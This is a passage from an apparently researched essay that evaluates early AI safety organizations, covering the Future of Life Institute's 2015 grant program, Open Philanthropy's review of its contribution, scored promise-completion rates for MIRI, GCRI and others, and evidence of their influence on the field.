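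The first round closed on 1 March. Applicants for a research project sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a list of their publications. A panel screened nearly 300 of these applications and invited some applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners by expected benefit per dollar.

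The institute encouraged applicants to list what they would produce by the end of each year. Such a list would make a proposal easy to score, but the institute published only short descriptions of the winning projects, and few of the descriptions name a specific product.

On 1 July the institute announced 37 grants. Of these, 32 were for research projects, four were for conferences and education, and one provided $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. MIRI, GCRI and CFAR all received money, as did researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The individual awards add up to $6.7 million, though the institute has also given the total as $6.5 million and $7.1 million. Conferences and education got about 7% of the money, compared with the roughly 15% that the call had suggested for education and outreach.

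The short timetable caused problems. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which sets out Open Philanthropy's reasons for contributing, reports that the institute told finalists they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the paperwork seemed excessive for so little money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds, possibly for this reason. Open Philanthropy thought this might help explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning.

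### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the good ones. It contributed $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

Open Philanthropy's money also solved a scheduling problem, because the institute did not have to spend it evenly. It had to spend Musk's contribution at $2 million a year for three years. If a quarter of the first year's $2 million had gone to one-year projects, $500,000 would have been left without a project in each of the next two years. Howie Lempel, who managed Open Philanthropy's grant, also helped spread the budgets of about ten projects over a longer period.

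Open Philanthropy also influenced the choice of projects. Its adviser Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that seemed unlikely to pass the first round. Ten advanced, and four received grants.

### Checking the results against the expectations

Open Philanthropy reviewed its contribution a year and a half after the projects began. It asked whether it had participated in the competition as expected, whether the competition had done the kinds of good it expected, which projects its money had made possible, and what it had learned. It had published its reasons for the grant in August 2015, before any project began, so readers can compare many of its later judgments with its original hopes.

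In the most useful part of its review, Open Philanthropy asks what its own money added. It supplied about a sixth of the combined funds, but Musk's money would have paid for most of the projects anyway. Instead of crediting itself with a sixth of everything the grantees produced, Open Philanthropy looked for projects that had been below the cutoff when it decided to contribute, and found about eight. This number is plausible because the 32 research projects received an average of $149,000, and eight grants of that size would total almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave.

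Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had thought it "very unlikely" that the competition would have funded these projects without its help, but it had since become less sure. It now thought the panel might have funded some of them by cutting other projects' budgets. In that case, part of its contribution had gone to larger grants for projects that would have won anyway.

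Open Philanthropy also sorted most of the 37 projects into groups.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Worth considering for direct funding; unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some might well have happened anyway; probably not worth funding directly |
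| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| CFAR and its summer program for students | 2 | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later funded both |

The groups contain 29 projects, and Open Philanthropy did not describe the other eight. It had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgments, but it doubted that the competition had been necessary for up to 14 of the 29. It named few projects, to protect people's reputations, so outsiders cannot check how it sorted them.

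The reviewers were not fully independent either. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions the review relies on heavily, had helped the institute run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and Lempel had taken part in the process he was judging. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part had justified the money, but was less sure they justified the large amount of time he spent.

### Forty-three papers and 87 workshops

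The institute reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy used these figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. It thought its own effect on them was probably small, because the grant competition would have gone ahead without it.

The number of papers is also less reliable than it appears. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists 43 publications, presumably the same 43. Two are technical reports and one is a working paper, so it was wrong to call them all peer-reviewed. One of the technical reports dates from 2013, two years before the competition. Three of the entries are MIRI results that Open Philanthropy covered in its 2016 review. The workshop figure counts both running an event and attending one, though attending takes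 much less work.

Open Philanthropy also looked for effects beyond the grantees. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had included language similar to the institute's in one of its calls for research after Stuart Russell, a grantee and adviser to the institute, argued for it. An NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter from Puerto Rico. This links the letter to a government funding decision but doesn't show that the grants contributed to it. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection with a DARPA program on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence.

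Open Philanthropy was surprised by how cheap many of the projects were. The three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year on average, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. This is probably partly because finalists were advised to keep their budgets under $100,000, advice that Open Philanthropy had itself described in 2015.

### Old research under a new name

The review made Open Philanthropy more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety to get a grant. For example, a computer scientist who already studies how programs reason under uncertainty can truthfully write that safer AI will need better reasoning. The grant then pays for papers the scientist was going to write anyway, so the funder has changed very little even if every promised paper appears.

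The institute favored work that nobody else would fund, but its rules also allowed research on near-term problems if the solutions might help with more advanced AI later. Almost any research on reliable software could meet that condition.

The table compares five projects with the institute's records, which stop in late 2016. The multi-year grants ran until August 2018, so an item missing from the records may have come later. The institute does not say which grant paid for which paper, so the matches are based on authors and subjects.

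| Researcher | Grant | Proposed work | Listed by late 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | A mathematical framework for giving machines human values | A paper presenting such a framework, and others on planning and on robots working with people |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | Fast reasoning about probabilities, with guaranteed accuracy | Four papers on the subject |
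| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Ways to learn what people want from their imperfect choices | Two papers and an online textbook |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | $116,974 | A book-length study of who is liable when an AI causes harm | One conference paper, but no book |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | AI guided by what a human overseer would have done | No paper by Christiano |

Ermon's project shows why relabelling is hard to detect. The four papers match the proposal closely, but one was online in October 2015, the month after the grants began, and two more were in the program of a conference the following February. Some of this research was probably under way before the money arrived. This is not a criticism of the work, which Open Philanthropy had picked out in 2015 as an example of a promising direction. The grant may also have allowed Ermon to do more of it, or to do it sooner.

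Russell's project is the clearest success. The proposal named its main technique, a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell and several colleagues published the idea in 2016. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works out a person's goal by watching what the person does. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine share the goal but only the person knows what it is, so the machine gains by watching and the person gains by teaching.

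In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. His 2015 grant may have helped him prepare for this, since the work it supported included a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI". But Russell was already a leading AI researcher who had spoken publicly about the risk, and he could probably have attracted the Open Philanthropy grant without it.

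Christiano's later work has much in common with his proposal, though his project would look like a failure if judged by the number of papers it produced. He went on to OpenAI, where he led a 2017 paper on training AI from human judgments of its behavior, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center. The $50,000 grant was not responsible for all of this work, because he had been writing about these problems before the competition. But a funder who stopped supporting people without papers in the first year would have made a mistake in dropping him.

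Evans continued at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also included the textbook in its plans for 2017. He later led Truthful AI, a safety research group. Ermon and Asaro stayed at their universities.

Some grantees published their work in forms other than papers. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that a $49,310 grant would help pay a part-time researcher for a year. AI Impacts published its forecasting research as articles on its website, and none of the 43 papers is by Katja Grace.

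A better test of relabelling would be to check whether the rejected applicants did their proposed work anyway. The institute turned down more than 250 proposals, some of them narrowly. If most of those researchers went ahead without a grant, the winners probably would have too. Open Philanthropy's review did not include this comparison, though the institute had the names and proposals needed for it.

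### What the institute did next

The institute had planned to spend Musk's remaining $4 million on whichever research areas proved most promising. In 2018 it ran a second grant competition, on the safety of artificial general intelligence. According to an archived Wikipedia article, ten researchers received a total of $2 million, which would be half of the remaining sum.

The Future of Life Institute's plans for 2016, described in the account of a $100,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, included a news service, a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, money for researchers to attend AI conferences, and its second AI safety conference. The conference opened at Asilomar in California on 3 January 2017, three days after the end of 2016. The institute's *Our history* does not mention the investment campaign, but records that the institute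 gathered support from 3,700 scientists for a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in July 2017.

Open Philanthropy had doubts about several of these plans. It thought the institute's early articles were unlikely to improve press coverage, and that a successful investment campaign would have only a weak effect on nuclear policy. The institute had brought attention and credibility to AI risk, but Open Philanthropy was not sure other causes needed them. This time it published its follow-up questions in advance, including the yes-or-no question of whether any university had shown signs of considering the change.

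The Asilomar conference produced principles for developing AI that came close to the safety guidelines the founders had wanted in 2014. California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in August 2018. The endorsement is a verifiable outcome, but endorsing principles is much easier than getting companies to follow them.

### From research grants to politics

In March 2023 the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it focused on imagined future dangers and neglected the harm AI was already doing. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. The letter started a worldwide argument about AI risk, but the developers did not pause.

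The letter also marked a change in the institute's relationship with AI companies. In 2015 the institute had invited their researchers to Puerto Rico and asked for more research, which the companies could support without hurting their business, but in 2023 it asked them to stop their most valuable work. In 2024 it began publishing an index in which independent experts, including Russell, assessed the safety practices of six companies and found serious shortcomings in all of them.

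The Future of Life Institute's spending also changed. In 2015, 89% went to research grants and 3% to outreach. According to its 2024 annual report, 49% of $17.4 million went to grants, 31% to policy work, and 12% to education and outreach. Some of the largest grants went to policy organizations, including $1.5 million for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI and global risk. The institute still supported technical research through fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

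It could afford this because Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a very large gift in 2021. The institute raised only about $85,000 in 2024 and paid for nearly everything from its endowment. This protects it from donor pressure but also leaves dissatisfied donors with little power to change its course. The five founders still made up its entire board. Richard Mallah, described in the 2015 report as one of the institute's hardest-working volunteers, was by then one of more than 20 paid staff.

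The institute says it helped to shape the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. It plausibly made some contribution, since it urged the European Commission in 2020 to consider what AI might be able to do in future, and Tegmark testified to the European Parliament about general-purpose AI in 2022. But many companies, governments and campaigners lobbied over the same law, and the institute's reports do not cite any legislator who says it changed their mind. It had less success in California, where the governor vetoed an AI safety bill that was its main concern in the United States that year.

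The Future of Life Institute did not start a dedicated program for its founders' other early aim, developing optimistic visions of the future, until January 2024, almost ten years after its launch. Political work has remained prominent since then. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions, according to the institute's website. In a newsletter that October, the institute described the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering it had held in Washington, and asked in the headline what Senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon agree on.

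## How many promises were kept, and of what kind

Nine of the organizations' plans contain 84 promises specific enough to score. The organizations delivered 43, partly delivered 23 and did not deliver 18. With half credit for partial delivery, the completion rate is 65%.

Two of the nine plans still need scores. One combines the steps Yudkowsky described in January 2001 with the Flare programming language project, which the Singularity Institute launched that July. By 2010 the institute had delivered one of the plan's five promises, tax-exempt status. It had partly delivered a second, since it had some money but no engineers. It had not produced the other three, which were the design, the AI and Flare. Counting the partial delivery as half, the rate is 30%.

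The other is the plan MIRI published in June 2014. The table scores ten promises from it, leaving out routine fundraising drives, vague aims, and ideas MIRI said it "may" try. The evidence comes mainly from MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). Each mark shows how far the promise had been kept by its deadline.

| Promise | Type | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce more technical research | Research | 14 papers and reports, up from ten | Delivered |
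| Hold workshops for experienced researchers | Research | None after the plan; the year's only workshop was in May | Not |
| Invite researchers to visit | Research | Eight visitors named | Delivered |
| Publish an overview of the research agenda | Research | Published | Delivered |
| Give tutorials in many cities | Outreach | None reported | Not |
| Release Yudkowsky's essays as a book in 2014 | Outreach | Released in March 2015 | Not |
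| Help fund a mathematics camp for teenagers | Outreach | Co-sponsored the 2014 camp | Delivered |
| Fund workshops that others organize | Outreach | 14 active groups | Delivered |
| Recruit more researchers | Institution-building | One joined, in March 2015 | Partly |
| Raise $1.7 million in 2014 | Institution-building | $1.24 million | Partly |

MIRI kept 60% of its promises. It chose to give up the workshops so that its researchers could write up existing results and it could concentrate on recruiting.

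### The pooled results

The next table sorts every promise by type. Research covers papers, studies, research workshops and attempts to solve problems. Outreach covers public conferences, websites, popular books, advice and policy work. Institution-building covers money, staff, new organizations and internal management. These types differ slightly from the headings in the Singularity Institute's 2011 plan, which, for example, counted donor relations as outreach. An entry of 4/8 means eight promises scored four points in total.

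| Plan and scoring date | Research | Outreach | Institution-building | All | Left out | Mainly self-assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute 2001, by 2010 | 0/3 | – | 1.5/2 | 1.5/5 (30%) | 0 | No |
| Singularity Institute 2010, June 2011 | 4/8 | 1.5/2 | 1/2 | 6.5/12 (54%) | 0 | Yes |
| Singularity Institute 2011, July 2012 | 1.5/4 | 4/5 | 8.5/11 | 14/20 (70%) | 0 | Yes |
| MIRI 2014, at each deadline | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 6/10 (60%) | Several | Yes |
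| Future of Humanity Institute 2017, April 2024 | 4.5/5 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 7.5/8 (94%) | At least 2 | No |
| GCRI 2019, end of year | 1.5/6 | 2.5/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 (42%) | 1 | Yes |
| GCRI 2020, end of year | 1.5/2 | 1/1 | 1.5/2 | 4/5 (80%) | 1 | Yes |
| GCRI 2021, end of year | 1.5/2 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 5.5/7 (79%) | 0 | Yes |
| MIRI 2024–25, late 2026 | 1/1 | 3.5/4 | – | 4.5/5 (90%) | 2 | Partly |
| **Total** | **18.5/35 (53%)** | **17.5/24 (73%)** | **18.5/25 (74%)** | **54.5/84 (65%)** | | |

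The total reflects the Singularity Institute and its successor, MIRI, more than the field as a whole, because they made 52 of the 84 promises. The table omits the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute because their plans were too vague, or their results too incompletely recorded, to calculate a rate. It also omits decisions to do less, which are easy to carry out. In its review of outreach in 2013, for example, MIRI reported that it had decided to reduce this work significantly and had done so.

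For 66 of the promises, the evidence of whether they were kept comes mainly from the organizations' own accounts. The rate for these is 62%, compared with 75% for the other 18, so the self-assessed results do not look inflated by comparison. But the 18 include eight from the Future of Humanity Institute, which had seven years to keep them. Without that institute, the overall rate is 62%.

### Why research did worse

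Research differs from the other two types by about 20 percentage points, but the gap within research is much larger. Five of the research promises required a new technology or the answer to an open question: an engineer's design for an AI, the AI itself, Flare, solutions to problems in Friendly AI, and an estimate of the level of AI risk. The Singularity Institute made all five and kept none of them. The other 30 research promises, mostly for papers and studies, have a rate of 62%.

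By contrast, the plans contain 14 promises to hold events, run websites or start organizations. The organizations delivered 11 of these and part of another, or 82% if the partial delivery counts as half. The undelivered promises were MIRI's workshops and tutorials in 2014.

MIRI also failed at two later research goals, which are too few and too loosely stated to add to the table. It did not produce the "naturalized AIXI" that Soares wanted by 2020, and its private research program of 2017 to 2020 largely failed. The main success was logical induction, though MIRI had not promised a solution by any date.

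Control over the result explains part of the difference. An organization's own staff can book a hall or put up a web page, but publishing a paper depends on a journal and raising money depends on donors. Setbacks of this kind held up half of the papers on the 2010 list. They also affected institution-building, where the plans include one fundraising target from MIRI and two from GCRI, none of which was met in time. Smaller drives over a few weeks did better, such as the one that raised $100,000 for the 2010 list.

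Control can't be the whole explanation, though, because nobody outside the Singularity Institute prevented it from finishing Flare or estimating the risk from AI. The lack of a known method seems more important here. A newcomer to organizing conferences can copy the steps others have used and estimate the cost, but nobody had ever designed a Friendly AI, so a planner could not tell whether it needed two more years or fifty.

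Difficulty affected whether promises were kept even when the method was known. GCRI knew how to study nanotechnology or the survivors of a catastrophe, but it had planned more studies than its few staff could do. The share of its promises that it kept rose from 42% to about 80% after it began setting easier goals. The Singularity Institute also chose easier work when it was short of people, putting much of its effort in 2011 and 2012 into founding CFAR.

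The comparison is also somewhat unfair to research, because the Singularity Institute's outreach promise was to hold an event, the Summit, while its research promise was to solve problems. If it had promised only to hold research workshops, it would probably have scored well. Outreach looks worse too when it is judged by results. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter but did not get the six-month pause the letter requested. The evidence therefore suggests that, in both outreach and research, these organizations usually produced things they knew how to make and usually failed when a promise required a discovery or someone else's cooperation.

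New organizations also took longer to build than the marks suggest. In 2013, the Cambridge centre, CSER, hoped to have a full team by spring 2014. According to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), it had one researcher in September 2015 and eight by the following August, after securing grants in 2015. Once the team was in place, it was productive, with 17 papers and a book in the half-year to May 2018, according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2018).

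### The planning fallacy

Shulman blamed the planning fallacy for many of the delays to the 2010 projects. This is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students close to finishing an honors thesis. An interviewer asked each student for three dates: a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

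| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. More than half the students missed even their pessimistic date. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

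A second study found the same bias in everyday tasks. Students expected to need 5.8 days for a piece of academic work and took 10.7. For chores such as fixing a bicycle, they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. The researchers told some students that their predictions would be checked, but this made no difference.

Outside deadlines did make a difference. Among 62 students whose academic work had an outside deadline, 81% met the deadline but only 39% finished by their own predicted date. This suggests another reason the organizations delivered so many events. A conference has a public date, speakers, and guests who have bought tickets. The 2011 strategic plan had no deadline, and nobody outside the Singularity Institute was waiting for most of its research.

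In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, while only 7% were about past experience and 3% about possible problems. The students tended to blame earlier delays on outside, temporary causes, which made those delays seem irrelevant to the next task. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by having students connect relevant past experiences with their predictions.

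The Singularity Institute's 2010 budgets, which left no time for problems, fit this description, as do the mostly temporary reasons GCRI gave for publishing little in 2019. Those reasons may well have been true, but similar ones come up in most years, so a planner who treats each as an exception will keep being late.

Nonprofits may have stronger reasons for optimism than students do. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. Donors read an ambitious plan before they give, and rarely reward accuracy afterward. Small organizations also tend to plan in groups. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study in which people who estimated a task's length together focused on their own and their teammates' abilities. The researchers suggested combining individual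 forecasts instead.

### Completion rates in medicine

Clinical trials allow a comparison with other research organizations. Each trial has a dated plan, the protocol, which an ethics committee approves before the trial begins. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (2025), Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues followed 347 trials that committees in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. They looked for the results about eight and a half years later.

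They found that 65.1% of the trials were complete, 31.1% had stopped early, and the status of the rest was unclear. A trial counted as stopped if its investigators said so or if it recruited less than 90% of its planned number of patients. Poor recruitment was the most common reason, accounting for 49 of the 108 stopped trials. These plans, too, depended on people the planners did not control. Over two decades, about three trials in ten have stopped early in each period the team has studied.

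The AI organizations' 65% includes half credit and the trials' 65.1% does not, so the match is a coincidence. A better comparison is the 51% of promises that the AI organizations delivered in full. The most comparable trials are probably the 166 without an industry sponsor, of which 61% were complete. Speich and colleagues also left out trials that never enrolled anyone. The AI organizations seem never to have begun work on eight of their promises after making them, and leaving those out raises the share delivered in full to 57%.

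On these figures, the AI safety organizations were not unusual. They did slightly worse than academic medical researchers, who had approved protocols and usually established methods, but better than students trying to meet their own predictions. The comparison is rough because a clinical trial is a single large project, while a promise could be anything from opening a savings account to solving an open problem.

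Small changes in what gets counted can also change such rates a lot. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 2,253 registered German trials, of which 74% were complete and 10% had stopped early. The rest had been withdrawn, had an unknown status or were in some other category. Counting only the complete and stopped trials raises the completion rate to 88.5%. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* similarly excludes withdrawn and ongoing trials, and also gives 88.5%, for 19,191 heart trials. Neither figure shows that those researchers kept more of their promises than the ones Speich and colleagues followed.

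### Candor and survival

The 65% figure is probably too low in one respect, because candid organizations score worse. In July 2012 Muehlhauser admitted that the Singularity Institute had done little on three goals: solving research problems, estimating AI risk and reaching the public. A less frank director could have pointed to the little progress made on each and called them partly delivered, which would have raised the 2011 plan's rate from 70% to 78%. The 2010 list has a score only because a reader asked about it and Shulman answered fully. The figure is probably too high in another respect, because the Future of Humanity Institute seems to have published no achievement reports from 2011 to 2015, so any promises it broke in those years are not counted.

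The figure is too high because organizations that fail often leave no record. The same bias appears in the German trials. Results were available for 78% of the completed trials but only 35% of those that had stopped early, so counting only trials with results would give a completion rate of 95% rather than 88.5%. Medicine at least has public registers that list many of the failures, whereas nobody kept a register of small AI safety groups.

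The number of such groups is unknown, but even a few could lower the pooled rate. If three forgotten groups had each made ten promises and kept none, the rate would fall from 65% to 48%. This possible error is larger than the one from candor, so the true rate for all early AI safety groups is more likely to be below 65% than above it.

### The Lifeboat Foundation

The Lifeboat Foundation, an American charity that wants to protect humanity from dangerous technologies, is still running but has left little trace in AI safety, even though some of its people knew the field. Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* (2006) lists Michael Anissimov as its fundraising director and Michael Vassar as its director of long-term strategy. Anissimov had become the Singularity Institute's advocacy director in 2004, according to Timelines, and Vassar later became the institute's president. By October 2006 the foundation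 had 221 scientific advisers.

The foundation's clearest promise was about space. Its founder, Eric Klien, told Space N Stuff that people would not be living off the planet until about 2020, and that this would be "a close call" because terrorists might release biological weapons first. The Oracle's *Group makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets* reports that each of the foundation's "Arks" would house 1,000 residents and 500 guests, and that the foundation's website had a detailed timeline. No Ark exists, although the design report, Dickey, Doehring and Globus's *Ark I*, describes the project as "an ongoing program".

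AIShield, the foundation's program for protecting people from unfriendly AI, promised much less. In the program's report, *AIShield* (by Bach, Berleant and Potapov), the foundation supports MIRI's Friendly AI proposal and suggests building AI systems with empathy. The report discusses ways AI might go wrong, from robot soldiers to an AI that eradicates malaria by killing all mammals. It gives no dates and doesn't commit the foundation to any particular product. In January 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation was still asking for money to "begin the early steps in constructing an AIShield".

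Under the scoring rule, the Ark counts as a failure and AIShield is too vague to score. Adding the foundation to the table would lower the pooled rate only from 65% to 64%, because nearly two decades of slow progress on AI would not count. Flare lowered the Singularity Institute's score because the institute had said exactly what it would build.

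## Which outputs proved influential

Evaluators can use five kinds of evidence, all incomplete, to judge whether an organization's work changed what anyone else believed, worked on or decided, which a completion rate does not show.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which papers other researchers used, or at least mentioned | Blogs, popular books and conversations |
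| Surveys of people in the field | What they remember as bringing them in | People who left or never joined, and influences they have forgotten |
| Career histories | The order of events in one person's life | What that person would have done otherwise |
| Policy documents | Whether an idea reached officials or companies | Where the idea came from |
| Testimony | Private events, such as an introduction to an investor | Anything the witness forgot or preferred to leave out |

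The source of an idea in a policy document can be hard to trace. AI companies' safety frameworks usually cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026). Yudkowsky was describing loss of control by 2003, but the companies could have taken the idea from many later writers. A named quotation is better evidence. Ough reports that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute in a 2021 speech to the United Nations, though this shows only that Ord's work reached Johnson's speechwriters.

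### What the published research shows

Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share about safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,290. Silva counted a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI, which excluded research on the reliability of ordinary software.

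In 2020, 20 years after the Singularity Institute began and six years after *Superintelligence* was published, only about one conference paper in 200 was about safety. Most of the field's growth came as language models became powerful and widely used. The early organizations may have helped make that growth possible, but they had not built a large academic field by themselves.

Silva, a critic of AI safety, thinks the field's founders shaped what it leaves out. Only 11% of the papers Silva classified as AI safety mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of those classified as AI ethics, and none of the safety papers made race a central subject. Part of this gap comes from Silva's method, which put each paper in a single category and listed discrimination under ethics. A paper mainly about racial bias would usually have counted as ethics, however much it said about safety.

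A second study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers. The two subjects were almost equally common, but about 83% of collaborations stayed within one of them. This fits the view that AI safety grew out of a distinct community with its own founders.

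Roytburg and Miller trace that community to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In their account, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned the philosophical worries into a technical agenda. They base this history on their reading of the literature, and their data cannot test it, because two people can write a paper together without either having read Bostrom. They also left out preprints and counted only conference publications from 2020 onward, so they missed most of what the early organizations wrote.

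### How people say they entered the field

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a more direct test by asking 217 people how they had come to work on risks to humanity's long-term future, or to consider doing so. It invited people whose careers it expected to do unusual good, according to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*. Rose guesses that a typical respondent spent about three hours on the questionnaire.

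Respondents first named, from memory, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Their 867 answers ranged from medical school to conversations with a particular friend. They then rated a list of 34 organizations, written works and meeting places. Each item earned one point if it had helped slightly, three if it had helped an ordinary amount and ten if it had helped a lot, and it lost points on the same scale if it had hindered them.

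Seven items did well however Rose counted:

- 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- Bostrom's works
- Yudkowsky's works
- the philosopher Peter Singer's works

CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI did as well on some measures but worse on others. Influence was spread more evenly than Open Philanthropy had thought likely. The best item got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and Rose reports that no item got more than a tenth of the total.

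The way Open Philanthropy asked the question changed the answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered from memory. OpenAI scored well partly because its own employees credited it and Open Philanthropy gave their answers extra weight.

The respondents were also mostly success stories, since people these groups had driven away were unlikely to be invited. Respondents gave negative answers more often about groups and writings from the rationalist community around LessWrong than about others, so these may have driven away more people than the survey could capture. According to Open Philanthropy, leaders of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the organizations under review, had advised on the questionnaire.

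*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) gives more recent figures, from a similar survey in 2023. It reports the answers of 329 people who named their four main influences without choosing from a list. The table shows the two most common answers and the five most closely connected with the early AI safety organizations.

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
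| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |

One person could name several of these, so adding up the last five lines could count some people more than once. Between 11% and 25% of respondents named at least one of those five. Neither MIRI nor CFAR appears in the published list, which includes influences named by as few as five people.

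Bergal warns that the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, and that the organizations being studied helped find some of the respondents. More people now enter AI safety without first joining the effective altruism movement. The figures are therefore better evidence about the people who built today's safety groups than about people joining them now.

Both surveys probably understate the influence of writers whose ideas reached people second-hand. According to Open Philanthropy, several people in 2020 credited the blog *Wait But Why* with introducing them to these ideas, but its article on superintelligence drew on Bostrom's work. Friends or other personal contacts also played some part in 36% of first encounters, and no question covered what those contacts had read.

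### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, later became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, went to America to look for their first investor. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel then backed the company.

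Other accounts broadly agree. Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind with Thiel. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis giving a nervous talk on building general AI in San Francisco in August 2010, evidently at that year's Summit. According to LittleSis, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, with no mention of an introduction. These accounts may all come from the same few people's memories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

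Hassabis and Legg already had a company to raise money for before the Summit, so it did not give them the idea for DeepMind. They might also have reached Thiel without it, since Legg knew Yudkowsky well enough to introduce Hassabis to him, and Thiel had been giving money to the Singularity Institute since 2006. The institute's contacts therefore seem to have mattered more than its conference.

It is harder to say whether DeepMind could have found another investor. Most investors then considered AI a dead end, and Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, had to argue for the investment, according to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026). But by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Google bought the company in 2014.

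Without Peter Thiel's investment, DeepMind might have started a year or two later, or its founders might have given up and joined a larger company. Either would have changed the history of AI, but probably wouldn't have shifted it by as much as a decade. Jaan Tallinn also invested, but played a smaller part than people sometimes suppose. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

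### Who read *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book reached people with the money and authority to act on it. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the startup investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to Ough. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Two months later, Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI.

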